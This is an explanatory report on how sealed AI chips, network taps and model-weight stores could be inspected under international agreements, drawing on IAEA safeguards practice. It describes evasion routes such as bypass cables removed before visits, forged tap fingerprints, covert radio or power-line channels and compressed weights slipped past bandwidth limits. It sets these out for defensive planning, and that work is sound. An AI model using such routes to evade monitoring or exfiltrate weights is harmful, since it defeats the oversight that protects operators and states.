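# Verifying sealed AI hardware and model-weight enclosures: inspection frequency and tamper detection

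## What is sealed, and what an inspection can establish

Researchers have proposed agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) that would keep certain equipment inside sealed or locked enclosures. This equipment would be the specialised chips that train and run AI models, the devices that monitor those chips, and the storage that holds finished models. An enclosure can be as small as the casing around one chip or as large as a building, and it is meant to stay closed except at openings that both sides have authorised. Someone has to decide how often to inspect it. A violation can run for months if inspections are rare, but frequent inspections take up staff time, cause downtime, and repeatedly bring outsiders close to valuable secrets.

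Verification of sealed AI hardware and model-weight enclosures is still at the proposal stage. Most practical experience with seals and scheduled checks comes from other fields, such as nuclear inspection, arms control and the payment-card industry.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a study by Harack, Trager and colleagues of how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements, calls the two parties the prover and the verifier. The prover owns or operates the equipment and must show that it follows the rules. The verifier checks the prover's claims. Under a treaty between rivals, each state would probably play both roles.

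A household electricity meter is a small version of the same arrangement, with the householder as the prover and the electricity company as the verifier. The company closes the meter's cover with a wire and a numbered tag, and anyone who lifts the cover has to break the tag. Pliers can easily cut the tag, but it makes the meter tamper-evident, which means that opening the meter leaves a trace that the company can discover only by inspecting it. A tamper-responding meter would act at the moment of opening, for instance by sending an alarm. A tamper-responding computer might erase the cryptographic keys that make its data readable.

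The inspection interval, T, is the time between two checks of the same item. The detection probability per check, d, is the chance that one check finds tampering that is present. If a meter reader comes every 90 days and notices three out of four broken tags, T is 90 days and d is 0.75. If the visits are independent, a broken tag has a one-in-four chance of going unnoticed after one visit and a one-in-sixteen chance after two. The visits may well not be independent if the same person glances at the same spot each time.

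### The things inside the enclosure

The most obvious unit to seal is the accelerator server, a computer that holds several AI accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of AI models). Large models need many accelerators at once, so Harack and colleagues see a good case for enclosing a whole pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together on one task. Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, sells a rack-sized machine with 72 of them. Enclosing a whole rack or room also lets the verifier monitor older chips that have no monitoring functions of their own, by placing equipment at the boundary.

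Repairs are a drawback of larger enclosures, because accelerators fail fairly often and an operator will want to replace a dead one quickly. Harack and colleagues suggest leaving a dead chip in place if the operator can prove that it is switched off, or having an inspector from the verifier watch the repair. They do not know what it would cost to have an inspector at every repair.

Monitoring devices need protection too. The main example is the network tap, a device that intercepts traffic between the accelerators and their users, or between servers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes computing hashes, which are short digital fingerprints, of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) states that taps work only if they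 intercept all or almost all communication. A second cable could carry traffic around a tap without breaking its seal, so the seal has to protect the cabling as well as the box.

A sealed enclosure may also hold stored model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A server must load the weights into its own memory to run the model, so the enclosure protects the stored copy but not the copies on running servers.

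### Who might open it

The operator has the easiest access and, under a restrictive agreement, an obvious motive to do computing that the verifier does not know about. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, points out that the verifier would notice missing fingerprints if the operator switched off a tap, so a cheating operator has to make the monitoring hardware produce plausible false ones. One way to do that is to gain physical access to the device and modify or replace it, which a seal is meant to reveal.

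The operator may have its government's help. In Cankaya's worst case, the government colludes with all of its domestic companies. The verifier then cannot count on local guards or police as an independent safeguard, because they may be working for the prover.

An insider, such as a maintenance technician, may act for the operator or for a paying outsider, and can use an authorised opening to hide an unauthorised change. An outside thief wants the weights and does not care about the agreement. Harack and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 RAND report about securing weights, note that few institutions, if any, could hold off a sustained attack by the most capable attackers.

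The verifier is also a possible adversary. Cankaya assumes that a hostile verifier would try to steal the prover's weights, code and training data, possibly by compromising inspectors or guards. The prover could insist that inspection teams include people from different backgrounds who watch one another. Even so, each visit admits a party with a motive to steal, so the prover has a legitimate reason to want fewer visits.

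### Losses that an inspection can limit, and losses that it cannot

Some tampering does harm only while it lasts. Suppose an operator runs a cable around a tap the day after an inspection, and the next inspection is certain to find it. If the interval between inspections, T, is 90 days, the operator gets about three months of unrecorded computing, compared with a week if T is 7 days. More frequent inspections therefore reduce the harm from this kind of tampering.

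Copied weights are different because nobody can recall them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, contrasts computing hardware, which is physical and can be restricted, with data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and share. Weights are data in this sense. A one-terabyte file crosses a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about 13 minutes, so even a daily inspection would usually come after the copying had finished. The inspection would reveal the loss and might prevent a second one, and the prospect of discovery might deter a thief who has something to lose.

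| Tampering | Who gains, and what | What a later inspection can still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping an accelerator for an altered one | The operator gets computing that escapes the rules, or an outsider gets a way in to the data | Removal of the chip, though not recovery of data that has already leaked |
| Bypassing a monitor | The operator gets unrecorded computing | An end to the bypass, with a smaller loss if the check comes sooner |
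| Opening a rack or room | Anyone gets the chance to do any of the other things in this table | Depends on what the intruder did inside |
| Copying weights | A thief, an insider or a rival state gets the model | Discovery of the loss |

The two kinds of loss in the table can overlap. If an operator bypasses a tap to train a forbidden model, the harm can be limited until training finishes, but after that the model exists and can be copied. Inspections for this violation therefore need to be less than one training run apart. An altered chip can also cause harm that can't be limited afterwards. Harack and colleagues describe a case in which one modified device inside a pod gives an outsider access to large amounts of unencrypted data. They consider inspection of finished chips infeasible against that threat because inspectors would have to find a single bad device. Random inspection works better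 when a cheater has to alter many devices.

A copy of an encrypted weight file is useless without the keys, so the irreversible event is the loss of readable weights, or of the file together with its keys. A tamper-responding enclosure can prevent this loss by erasing the keys before an intruder reaches them, which no inspection schedule can do.

### Checking a state and checking a history

An inspector can check what is true now, such as whether the cable is in place, whether a server's serial number matches the register, and whether the camera is running. A careful inspector with the right access can often settle these questions on the spot. But a prover can restore the expected state in time for the visit, for example by unplugging a bypass cable the evening before, and will then pass.

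The other question is whether anyone has opened the box since the last visit. Looking at a cable cannot answer it. The inspector needs something that changes irreversibly when the box is opened, or a record that covers the whole period. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened the box since the verifier attached it, provided nobody could have repaired or replaced the seal. This inference depends mostly on ruling out repair and replacement, so Cankaya's proposal does not rely on tamper-evident seals as the only layer of defence. It also assumes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards monitor the site.

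History matters more for AI chips than for most sealed objects because a chip's present state is so hard to check. According to Harack and colleagues, there is no known way to image an advanced chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying it, and no known way to prove that two chips are identical. An inspector can confirm that a chip with the right markings sits in the right slot, but this does not show whether someone altered its circuits. The verifier therefore has to rely on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record, kept by seals and cameras, that an item has not changed since it was last verified.

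Such a record starts when the verifier closes the enclosure, so it cannot reveal that a chip was already compromised. This is one reason to put a lot of effort into the first inspection. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to work intensively at first and return intermittently, when the operator wants to change the hardware, when the verifier demands a visit, or at random. Every authorised repair also interrupts the record. Unless an inspector watches the work, the verifier has to examine the contents again and start a new record.

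A seal also provides no evidence about anything outside it. Even a perfect history of one rack does not rule out an undeclared rack in the next building, which inspectors would need other methods to find.

### The legal position in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no AI law or agreement appears to both require sealed hardware and set how often someone must inspect it. This conclusion is firmest for the US bills on chip exports. It is less certain for US state laws, the detailed EU rules and current talks between governments, any of which could include such a clause.

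*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the field in April and found that the EU, US and UK approaches all relied on developers' own figures for the computing they use, with no independent technical means of checking them. International proposals were still conceptual or in early negotiation. Ansari argues that they should aim for tamper-evident assurance, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, rather than wait for tamper-proof hardware. Experts disagree about how far off the stronger hardware is. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates for hardware-based verification between states ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

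The US Chip Security Act, a bill to stop exported AI chips from reaching countries such as China, comes closest to requiring inspections. The July 2025 *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" among the acceptable security mechanisms, along with company certifications and remote checks of a chip's location. It does not require sealing or set an interval for the audits or inventories. It also specifies that nothing in the act directs the government to require mechanisms that might hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch, so it would not compel the more drastic tamper responses.

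A House committee approved a later version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, quotes that version. It would still make audits optional and only "periodic", let the Commerce Department choose among the mechanisms, and require exporters to report evidence of tampering. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that carrying out the bill would take ten full-time government employees and cost $12 million over 2026–2031. The estimate covers work on regulations, licences, unlicensed exporters and reports to Congress, but not field inspection.

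The bill is mainly about where chips are. An auditor who finds a server at its approved address has confirmed where it is now, but not whether anyone opened it last month. Citing unnamed sources, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Congress had not yet passed the package.

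Two measures already announced also focus on location and identity. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began to require overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia and some other countries to identify their end users (*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, The Korea Times, 2026). Nvidia then announced that some overseas cloud companies will have to run its software to verify which chips they hold and where, and that it will check customer sites after delivery (*Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, CBS News). CBS News does not say how often Nvidia will check the sites.

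## Choosing what to monitor continuously and what to inspect at intervals

Only some items in a data centre need an inspection interval. A camera can record a doorway continuously, but a seal is useful only when an inspector reads it, so someone has to set the interval, T. Inspection achieves little, however frequent, for items such as a chip with a flaw that nobody can see. The only guidance on sorting items this way comes from a few proposals, two of which are working papers open to correction.

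### Cankaya's division of the equipment

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the most explicit division, for a data centre covered by an agreement between rival states. He would continuously monitor the outer perimeter, the people who enter and leave, the devices they touch inside, any suspicious radio or acoustic signals from the servers, and the cabling of the taps and sensors. Inspectors would occasionally check random samples of the analog (non-digital) components that control where data can flow, as well as the sensors, the origin of each device and any seals. He would never trust the other side's chips, even after an inspection, and would trust its software only if it can be mathematically proved correct.

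Cankaya bases this list on his research and on conversations with security experts, and he asks readers to say where they disagree. He asserts the items without giving a separate reason for each, but readers can infer most of the reasons from the rest of his design.

Cables need constant monitoring because moving one is quick and easy to undo, so an operator could remove a bypass before each visit.

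Radio and acoustic signals leave nothing to find once transmission stops, so the sensors that detect them have to run all the time. An operator who cannot touch the cables might try to pass data in and out of the servers by radio or through the power lines, which Cankaya considers the highest-capacity hidden channels. He thinks that holding such channels below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte weight file would take about 250 years to transmit, but the same channel could carry more than ten million characters of text a day.

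The verifier would install these sensors, so the prover could reasonably worry that one of them, such as a microphone in a server room, hides a spying device. Cankaya therefore allows the sensors to send the verifier only an alarm. The verifier then cannot distinguish a sensor that has detected nothing from one that somebody has disabled, but occasional tests would show which sensors still work. He leaves open what kind of alarm channel could withstand a hostile state.

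People and the perimeter should be monitored continuously because almost every physical change requires somebody to be in the room. If the monitoring records who touched which rack, inspectors can use that record in their occasional inspections to check the racks that were handled, along with a random sample of the others.

Most of the items that Cankaya would inspect only occasionally would still show evidence of tampering when the inspector arrives. An optical splitter, which copies the light in one fibre into two, can be as simple as two glass strands fused together. An inspector can examine it under a microscope, and it contains no reprogrammable logic. Some checks might destroy the part, so he wants these parts to be replaceable while the system is running. An inspector could then take one to a laboratory at short notice, leaving the prover little time to substitute a clean one.

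Both parties would test the sensors, the verifier to confirm that they still work and the prover to confirm that they do nothing else. Seals come last in the list, with the qualification "if present". Checking a sample of them makes sense as long as a broken seal stays broken, because a cheater would then go undetected only if every sample missed the damaged ones.

Researchers have shown that someone in a chip factory can sabotage a circuit by changing how impurities are distributed in the silicon, without adding a component or altering the layout. Cankaya calls this nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. He also says that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed for all but extremely minimal chips. For this kind of sabotage, the detection probability d is close to zero, and a shorter T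 does not help if every visit misses it.

His design therefore does not rely on inspecting chips. Each party supplies processors that it trusts, all the processors work on the same data, and no result leaves the room until the outputs match. A hidden flaw in one side's processor would then cause a mismatch, unless the other processors had the same flaw.

The right amount of monitoring also depends on what a room contains. Cankaya's design includes an auditing room where the verifier's own programmable machines handle the prover's unencrypted data. Even a few bits leaked from this room could matter, whereas a slow leak from the main server halls is tolerable. The auditing room might hold as few as three racks, so it is practical to guard it much more strictly than a whole data centre.

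### What other proposals monitor and what they inspect

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), also from MIRI, proposes inspections, with continuous monitoring added where inspections fall short. States would declare their data centres and keep a register of the chips in them, and inspectors would visit to confirm that a random sample of the expected chips was present. If visits might be too infrequent to catch chips being moved and used, the data centre would also need cameras and perimeter controls.

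Their main tool for this is the jointly monitored portal, an entrance that both parties watch and that everything going in or out must pass through. They take the idea from START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, and estimate that data centres could have such portals within two years. The fences and cameras that data centres already have would probably be good enough if both parties could monitor them. They think inspectors would more likely install their own cameras inside the building than share the operator's. These cameras should point at the chips to record anyone substituting hardware, tampering with it or changing the cables that limit how fast groups of chips can communicate.

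Scher and Thiergart also describe how one visit can make later monitoring more informative. An inspector reads the code that some chips are running and records the chips' power use at the same time. After that, the verifier needs only a power meter, and investigates if the readings drift too far from the recorded pattern. Revealing the code is still a large concession, but the prover has to do it only once.

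*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, ranging from security features in the chips, through taps and sensors, to whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The taps and sensors would sit in tamper-evident enclosures, and inspectors would routinely check a random sample for tampering. To address the prover's fear of the inspectors, a footnote suggests that the prover's representatives accompany them continuously, as has been done in nuclear arms control for decades.

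The prover would also carry out inspections. Because the monitoring devices could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage, Baker and colleagues want the prover to scan them physically and take apart a random sample. Each dismantled device needs a replacement and a new seal, so the two parties' inspection schedules affect each other.

Baker and colleagues class cameras as supplementary, whereas Cankaya considers physical monitoring necessary. Much of this difference comes from how they frame the question. Baker and colleagues ask whether a mechanism could verify part of an agreement by itself, and a camera cannot show what a chip is computing. Cankaya asks whether the rest of his system would still be reliable if nobody guarded it. Baker and colleagues also suggest tamper-evident cameras to defend against physical attacks on chips, so they would probably want cameras in the same places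 as Cankaya.

One check borrowed from the International Atomic Energy Agency does not need a regular interval. Inspectors visit a facility during construction and compare it with the declared design to make sure it has no hidden rooms, which is easier before the walls are closed up.

Ansari rates on-site inspection as "currently deployable", the highest of his four grades of feasibility, but says it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. He also cites an auditing framework whose top level combines short-notice visits, destructive testing of hardware samples and continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception. Its developers consider the highest levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Inspectors can therefore visit data centres today, but visits alone fall well short of what a treaty between rivals might need.

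### How the size of the enclosure changes the work

The Oxford study by Harack and colleagues, which favours enclosing whole pods, treats the choice of what to enclose as part of deciding what to monitor continuously and what to inspect at intervals. A larger enclosure has fewer seals to check and holds more equipment that nobody needs to inspect individually, but the operator has to open it more often for repairs.

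Suppose a site has 7,200 accelerators, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given month. If the verifier seals racks of 72, about 52 of the 100 enclosures will contain at least one failed accelerator by the end of the month. If the verifier seals servers of eight, about 70 of the 900 enclosures will. Repairing every failure would expose about 3,700 accelerators with sealed racks and 560 with sealed servers.

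Sealing whole racks therefore saves work on seals but adds work on repairs. A verifier who chooses racks will have to either have someone watch many of the repairs or re-examine half the site every month. Leaving dead chips in place, as Harack and colleagues suggest, would avoid most of these openings but reduce computing capacity somewhat. The rate of one in a hundred is only an assumption, and a real schedule would need the operator's own failure records.

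Baker and colleagues estimate that verifying claims with small margins of error might take a tap or sensor for every data-centre AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. One sensor per rack would require far fewer devices but give less precise measurements. Inspectors may also have to check each device later.

Scher and Thiergart suggest moving AI chips into a small number of data centres. Different companies could still own the chips and use them remotely. There would be fewer entrances and perimeters to monitor, and inspectors would travel less, but the number of racks would stay about the same.

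### Whether a secure enclosure could replace guards and visits

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), proposed by Petrie and colleagues, would move much of the monitoring inside a tamper-proof enclosure that holds the AI chip and a small secure processor next to it. In the version Ansari describes, the secure processor monitors every instruction and data transfer to and from the AI chip. It could count the chip's operations, identify the training data, or help prove that certain operations never took place. If the enclosure detects an intrusion, it wipes its secret keys and may permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

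A verifier could then check a chip remotely by requesting a signed statement from the secure processor. The processor could also enforce a rule, such as blocking the chip from running without a current licence. According to Baker and colleagues, the earlier FlexHEG proposals emphasised servers locked in this way, while a 2025 version is closer to a network tap.

With this approach, fewer people would need access to the data centre. Scher and Thiergart think that strong mechanisms of this kind might even remove the need to know where the chips are. They expect the secure processor to be easier to build than a new AI chip, because it can be much slower and simpler. In November 2024 they judged that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

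Ansari adds two points in favour of enclosures. First, designers can concentrate their defences on one hardened perimeter instead of protecting thousands of small circuits across a chip. Second, attacks on individual devices are hard to scale. A state with a suitable laboratory could edit the circuits of one chip, but editing thousands of chips one at a time would be implausibly expensive.

Cankaya is more sceptical and thinks full assurance against a highly capable state is unlikely in the near future, and may never be possible, because nobody fully knows what such a state can do. An attacker can also practise in secret on copies of the equipment until a method works reliably. For these reasons, his design does not rely on seals alone.

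The record of security hardware gives him some support. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. One expert told them that the security community had broken every such module it got hold of. This evidence is indirect because it concerns security chips rather than purpose-built enclosures, and the expert's remark is one person's recollection. But a FlexHEG also depends on a security chip, so a strong enclosure would not be enough if the chip were weak.

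A failure could also go unnoticed if the agreement had replaced its guards and visits with signed statements. Scher and Thiergart identify theft of a device's private key as the main danger, because another chip could then use the key to impersonate the original. The statements would keep arriving as normal, so they would not reveal the theft.

As with random inspection, the protection a secure enclosure offers depends largely on how many devices the cheater has to alter. Hiding a large training run would mean altering thousands, so having to attack each one is a real obstacle, but stealing the weights may require altering only one. A single operation to insert a backdoor at the factory would compromise a whole production run, and Ansari regards this as the more serious threat from states. Secure enclosures are therefore more promising against large-scale hidden computing than against theft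 or a compromised supplier.

In April 2026, seventeen months after Scher and Thiergart's estimate, Ansari still classed FlexHEGs as plausible but without working prototypes. The estimate assumed that someone would do the engineering, but Baker and colleagues put grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 at only $4.1 million. Petrie and colleagues, as Ansari quotes them, are confident that some variant is feasible, but accept that early versions may be less secure and that reaching high standards of physical security could take several years.

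The proposals differ more about the long run than about the next few years. Fitting a FlexHEG to an existing chip requires finding the chip and getting physical access to it, so even a successful programme would begin with visits. According to Ansari, Petrie and colleagues also doubt that fully automatic compliance checks on the device are realistic, partly because states would see them as violating their sovereignty. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access, such as inspections of data centres, can often substitute for technology that is not ready. An agreement signed soon would have to rely on such access. Ansari's preferred standard, hardware that shows evidence of an attack, also requires someone to visit and look for that evidence.

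### The intervals that the proposals give

None of these proposals attaches a number of days to its physical inspections.

| Proposal | Monitored continuously | Checked by visits | Interval between visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cankaya | Perimeter, people, emissions and cabling | Random samples of analog parts, sensors, device origins and seals | None given |
| Scher and Thiergart | Entrances, perimeter and chips, if routine visits are too infrequent | Identity and number of chips | "Routine", without a figure |
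| Baker and colleagues | Data centres, with cameras as a supplement | A random sample of tamper-evident enclosures | "Routinely", without a figure |
| Harack and colleagues | Traffic at the enclosure's boundary | Enclosures and changes to hardware | Intensive at first, then on request, on demand or at random |
| Ansari | Power use and cloud providers' records | Data centres, chip factories and storage sites | "Periodic or surprise", without a figure |

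Cankaya gives a daily schedule for auditing computing work. He imagines 200,000 accelerators that handle about 17 billion requests a day. The prover would use another 100 processors to prove mathematically that about 11,000 randomly selected requests ran as claimed. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. The calculation is based on the measured computation needed for proofs with a fairly small model, and he estimates that each proof would take ten times as much computation with a model 100 times larger.

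Daily checks are practical here because computers run them on stored records, and no inspector has to enter the building. Daily seal checks would be hard to justify because inspecting 11,000 enclosures a day would take a large staff and bring them close to the prover's hardware every day. Cankaya also wants to eliminate manual inspection wherever possible.

Of all the proposals, Scher and Thiergart's condition for adding cameras comes closest to a rule for setting T. Under this condition, visits are too infrequent if someone could move chips and use them before the next visit. To apply it, a verifier first has to decide how long the chips could be missing before the loss matters.

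## Setting how late detection may come

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long had to decide how late it can acceptably discover that nuclear material is missing. Under a system called safeguards, it inspects civil nuclear sites to check that states are not turning the material into weapons. *Timely Detection Under the State-level Concept* (Larrimore, 2012) quotes the objective in the IAEA's comprehensive agreements as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material, where diversion means taking declared material out of peaceful use. To plan inspections, the agency had to put numbers on both "significant" and "timely".

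### How the IAEA sets its deadlines

The IAEA's current *Safeguards Glossary*, published in 2022, defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. For plutonium this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for losses during manufacture, so they are not the minimum amounts that would sustain a chain reaction.

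The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The estimates are for a state that has already built the necessary plants, tested its processes with substitute materials, and assembled the non-nuclear parts. They leave out the time to transport the material to the plant and to assemble the finished weapon.

The agency derived its timeliness goals, the longest acceptable delays between diversion and detection, from these times. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary gives one goal for each of three classes of material. The first two are fresh and irradiated direct-use material, which can go into a weapon without further enrichment or conversion in a reactor. Irradiation makes the material highly radioactive and slower to process. The third class is indirect-use material, such as ordinary reactor fuel before use, which would need much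 more work.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds and mixtures | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
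| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months | One year |

The detection goals can allow more time than conversion takes. A state that diverted plutonium metal could have its weapon parts ready about three weeks before the one-month deadline for detection. The 2001 edition requires only that detection and conversion times correspond "approximately", and the worst-case assumptions about preparation leave some margin. But the agency did not shorten the goals to give other governments time to respond.

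The timeliness goals are also meant for detecting abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once or within a short time. The IAEA looks for gradual removal by comparing the records with the material present over a longer accounting period.

### Replacing fixed goals with an analysis of each state

The timeliness goals were part of the Safeguards Criteria, rules the agency developed between 1988 and 1995 that specified how often and how thoroughly inspectors should check each type of facility. The agency made the rules uniform across states because it assumed that it could not rule out any state's ability to process diverted material.

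Undeclared nuclear activities were then discovered in some states, and more frequent visits to declared sites would not have revealed them. During the 1990s the IAEA began to consider each state's nuclear activities as a whole. It later told its governing board that work under the criteria had focused more on completing the listed activities than on achieving their purpose (IAEA, 2014). It planned to stop carrying out those activities "mechanistically".

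Under the state-level approach, analysts first work out the plausible routes by which a state could acquire a significant quantity of weapon-ready metal. For example, a state might divert spent fuel from a declared reactor, secretly extract the plutonium, and convert it to metal at a hidden site. The analysts estimate how long each route would take and set a target for detecting each step, such as a required probability of detection within a given period. They choose the inspections and their frequency only after setting these targets.

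This changes the meaning of "detection time". In 2001 it was the maximum delay the agency would accept, whereas in the 2022 glossary it is an estimate of the time available to detect a step, for example from the diversion to the end of the route. The 2022 edition still gives conversion times, but its chapter on safeguards concepts has no entry for the fixed goals of one month, three months and one year.

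The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the latest version of the method, which sorts routes into those that would take two years or less, two to five years, and five years or more. The agency checks shorter routes and more sensitive materials more often and more intensively. To make the estimates consistent, experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the agency define a model secret facility with standard processing times.

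By mid-2025 the agency had applied the revised method to 45 states. For almost all of them, the expected number of field activities stayed the same or fell. All 45 had already received the "broader conclusion", the agency's finding that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The agency was still adapting the method for states without that finding. In 2014 it planned to keep basing its checks of those states' declared facilities mainly on the activities in the old criteria, so the fixed goals probably still influence many inspection schedules.

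A broader conclusion can justify a later deadline. Cooley and Moran, in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, give the example of spent reactor fuel, for which the agency might accept slower detection. A plausible reason is that a state with no hidden plant for extracting plutonium would have to build one first. Cooley and Moran also point out that poor cooperation may force inspectors to do more work but does not change the available routes to a weapon. On this view, the deadline depends on what a state could do more than on how well it cooperates.

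The flexible approach is harder for outsiders to check. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, complained that the agency's guidelines still required minimum quantity and timeliness goals, but its annual report no longer showed whether inspectors had met them (FDD 2017). A fixed goal of one month at least lets other governments see when an inspection is late. An AI agreement between rivals might need that visibility more than an efficient schedule, especially in its early years, when the verifier has no record to support a broader conclusion.

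### The rule for an AI enclosure

For AI the equivalent of conversion time is the time that a tamperer needs to cause harm that nobody can undo. In the worst case, tampering starts just after an inspector leaves, so the verifier loses a full inspection interval, T, before the next visit. The inspection, the analysis of the evidence and the response then take more time. The schedule works only if

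T + inspection time + analysis time + response time < the time the tamperer needs.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sets a similar standard, that detection should come before a state gains "any meaningful unauthorized advantage". The rule here is stricter because it also counts the time it takes to respond, until the forbidden computing stops or the intruder loses access.

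Suppose an inspection takes two days, analysis five and the response seven, for a total of 14 days. A seven-day response is optimistic for a dispute between states. If the tamperer needs 29 days, T has to be less than 15 days, but if the response alone takes a month, no value of T is short enough and hiring more inspectors would not help.

The rule also works only if the next inspection finds the tampering. If the detection probability per check, d, is only 0.75, the verifier may want two checks before the deadline. Two full intervals must then fit into the available 15 days, so T falls to about a week.

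### How long a hidden training run takes

The computing needed to train a model is the total number of arithmetic operations. The training time is this total divided by the product of the number of accelerators, the speed of each, and utilisation, which is the fraction of that speed the software achieves.

A site with 10,000 accelerators, each capable of 10^15 operations a second (roughly the rated speed of Nvidia's H100), would perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second at 40% utilisation. It would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290 days.

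If the operator diverts only a tenth of the accelerators, both runs take ten times as long, so reaching 10^25 takes about 290 days and reaching 10^26 takes almost eight years. A verifier confident of noticing any larger diversion immediately, perhaps through network taps, could therefore inspect much less often.

| Accelerators diverted | Time to 10^25 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
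| 1,000 | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 290 days |
| 20,000 | 14 days | 145 days |
| 200,000 | 35 hours | 14 days |

The last row uses the size of the site that Cankaya imagines for his daily audits. If the whole site were diverted, visits could not meet the 35-hour deadline, so the verifier would have to rely on continuous monitoring. Diverting a tenth of the site would reach 10^25 in about 14 days, and the assumed inspection, analysis and response would take up all of that time. Newer, faster chips would shorten all these times, as would better software. Raising utilisation from 40% to 60%, for example, would cut 29 days to 19.

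The totals of 10^25 and 10^26 are thresholds in current law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exceeding either threshold brings duties, such as managing risks and reporting incidents, but is not itself a violation. A treaty could use either number as a limit, although legislators did not choose them to estimate how much hidden computing would be dangerous.

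An operator could spread the run across several inspection intervals. Training software regularly saves its progress, so the operator could pause the run, restore the cabling before an inspection, and resume afterwards. If the inspection misses the interference, the operator loses a few days but keeps the computing already done. This resembles the slow diversion that the IAEA looks for through nuclear material accounting.

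Scher and Thiergart suggest similar bookkeeping. The data centre records how it used its chips, the verifier checks the records, and the operator shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. At the assumed speed and utilisation, 10^25 operations take about 6.9 million chip-hours. A site with 10,000 accelerators has about 88 million chip-hours a year, so ruling out one such run would require verified records for more than 92% of them. The site could finish at most one run of 10^26 operations in a year, even if none of its computing were verified. Scher and Thiergart expect the operator's argument to be hard to make for most ways of classifying workloads, because a determined state would try to disguise its work.

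The verifier also has to add up unexplained hours across sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training, in which separate data centres work on one model, could let a state combine clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips. Ten sites that each divert 1,000 accelerators could together reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days if the links between them caused no delay, and somewhat later in practice. An inspector who considered each site alone would calculate a deadline of 290 days. The IAEA's practice of analysing the state as a whole would avoid this mistake.

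### Why visits cannot protect weights

Copying model weights takes far less time than training a model. A one-gigabit-per-second link can transmit one terabyte (8 × 10^12 bits) in about 2.2 hours, and someone who already has a copy on a portable drive can carry it out of the building in minutes. Even hourly inspections would come too late to stop the drive from leaving, and they would leave little more than an hour to analyse the evidence and respond to a network transfer.

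Something therefore has to prevent the copying or stop it within minutes. The verifier or the operator could limit how fast data leaves over the network. A limit of about 3 megabits a second would stretch the copying of one terabyte to 30 days, long enough for inspections to be able to catch it. But a thief who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size could get them out in about a week.

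A limit this tight would suit a store that rarely sends anything out, but not a site that serves many users. Cankaya's hypothetical site handles about 17 billion requests a day. At 3 megabits a second, each answer could be only about two characters long. Scher and Thiergart propose bandwidth limits for groups of chips, but mainly to keep those chips out of distributed training runs while still letting text answers through. The limit that protects the weights would have to be much lower. A busy site would need another way to distinguish answers from stolen weights, such as checking that the outgoing data match the requests.

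Disconnecting a store of model weights from outside networks, known as air-gapping, prevents theft over those networks. Cankaya lists it among his defences against leaks, along with physical monitoring and wiping memory. Air-gapping does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. Guarding against that requires guards who search everyone leaving, a rule that nobody enters the store alone, and encryption of the stored weights.

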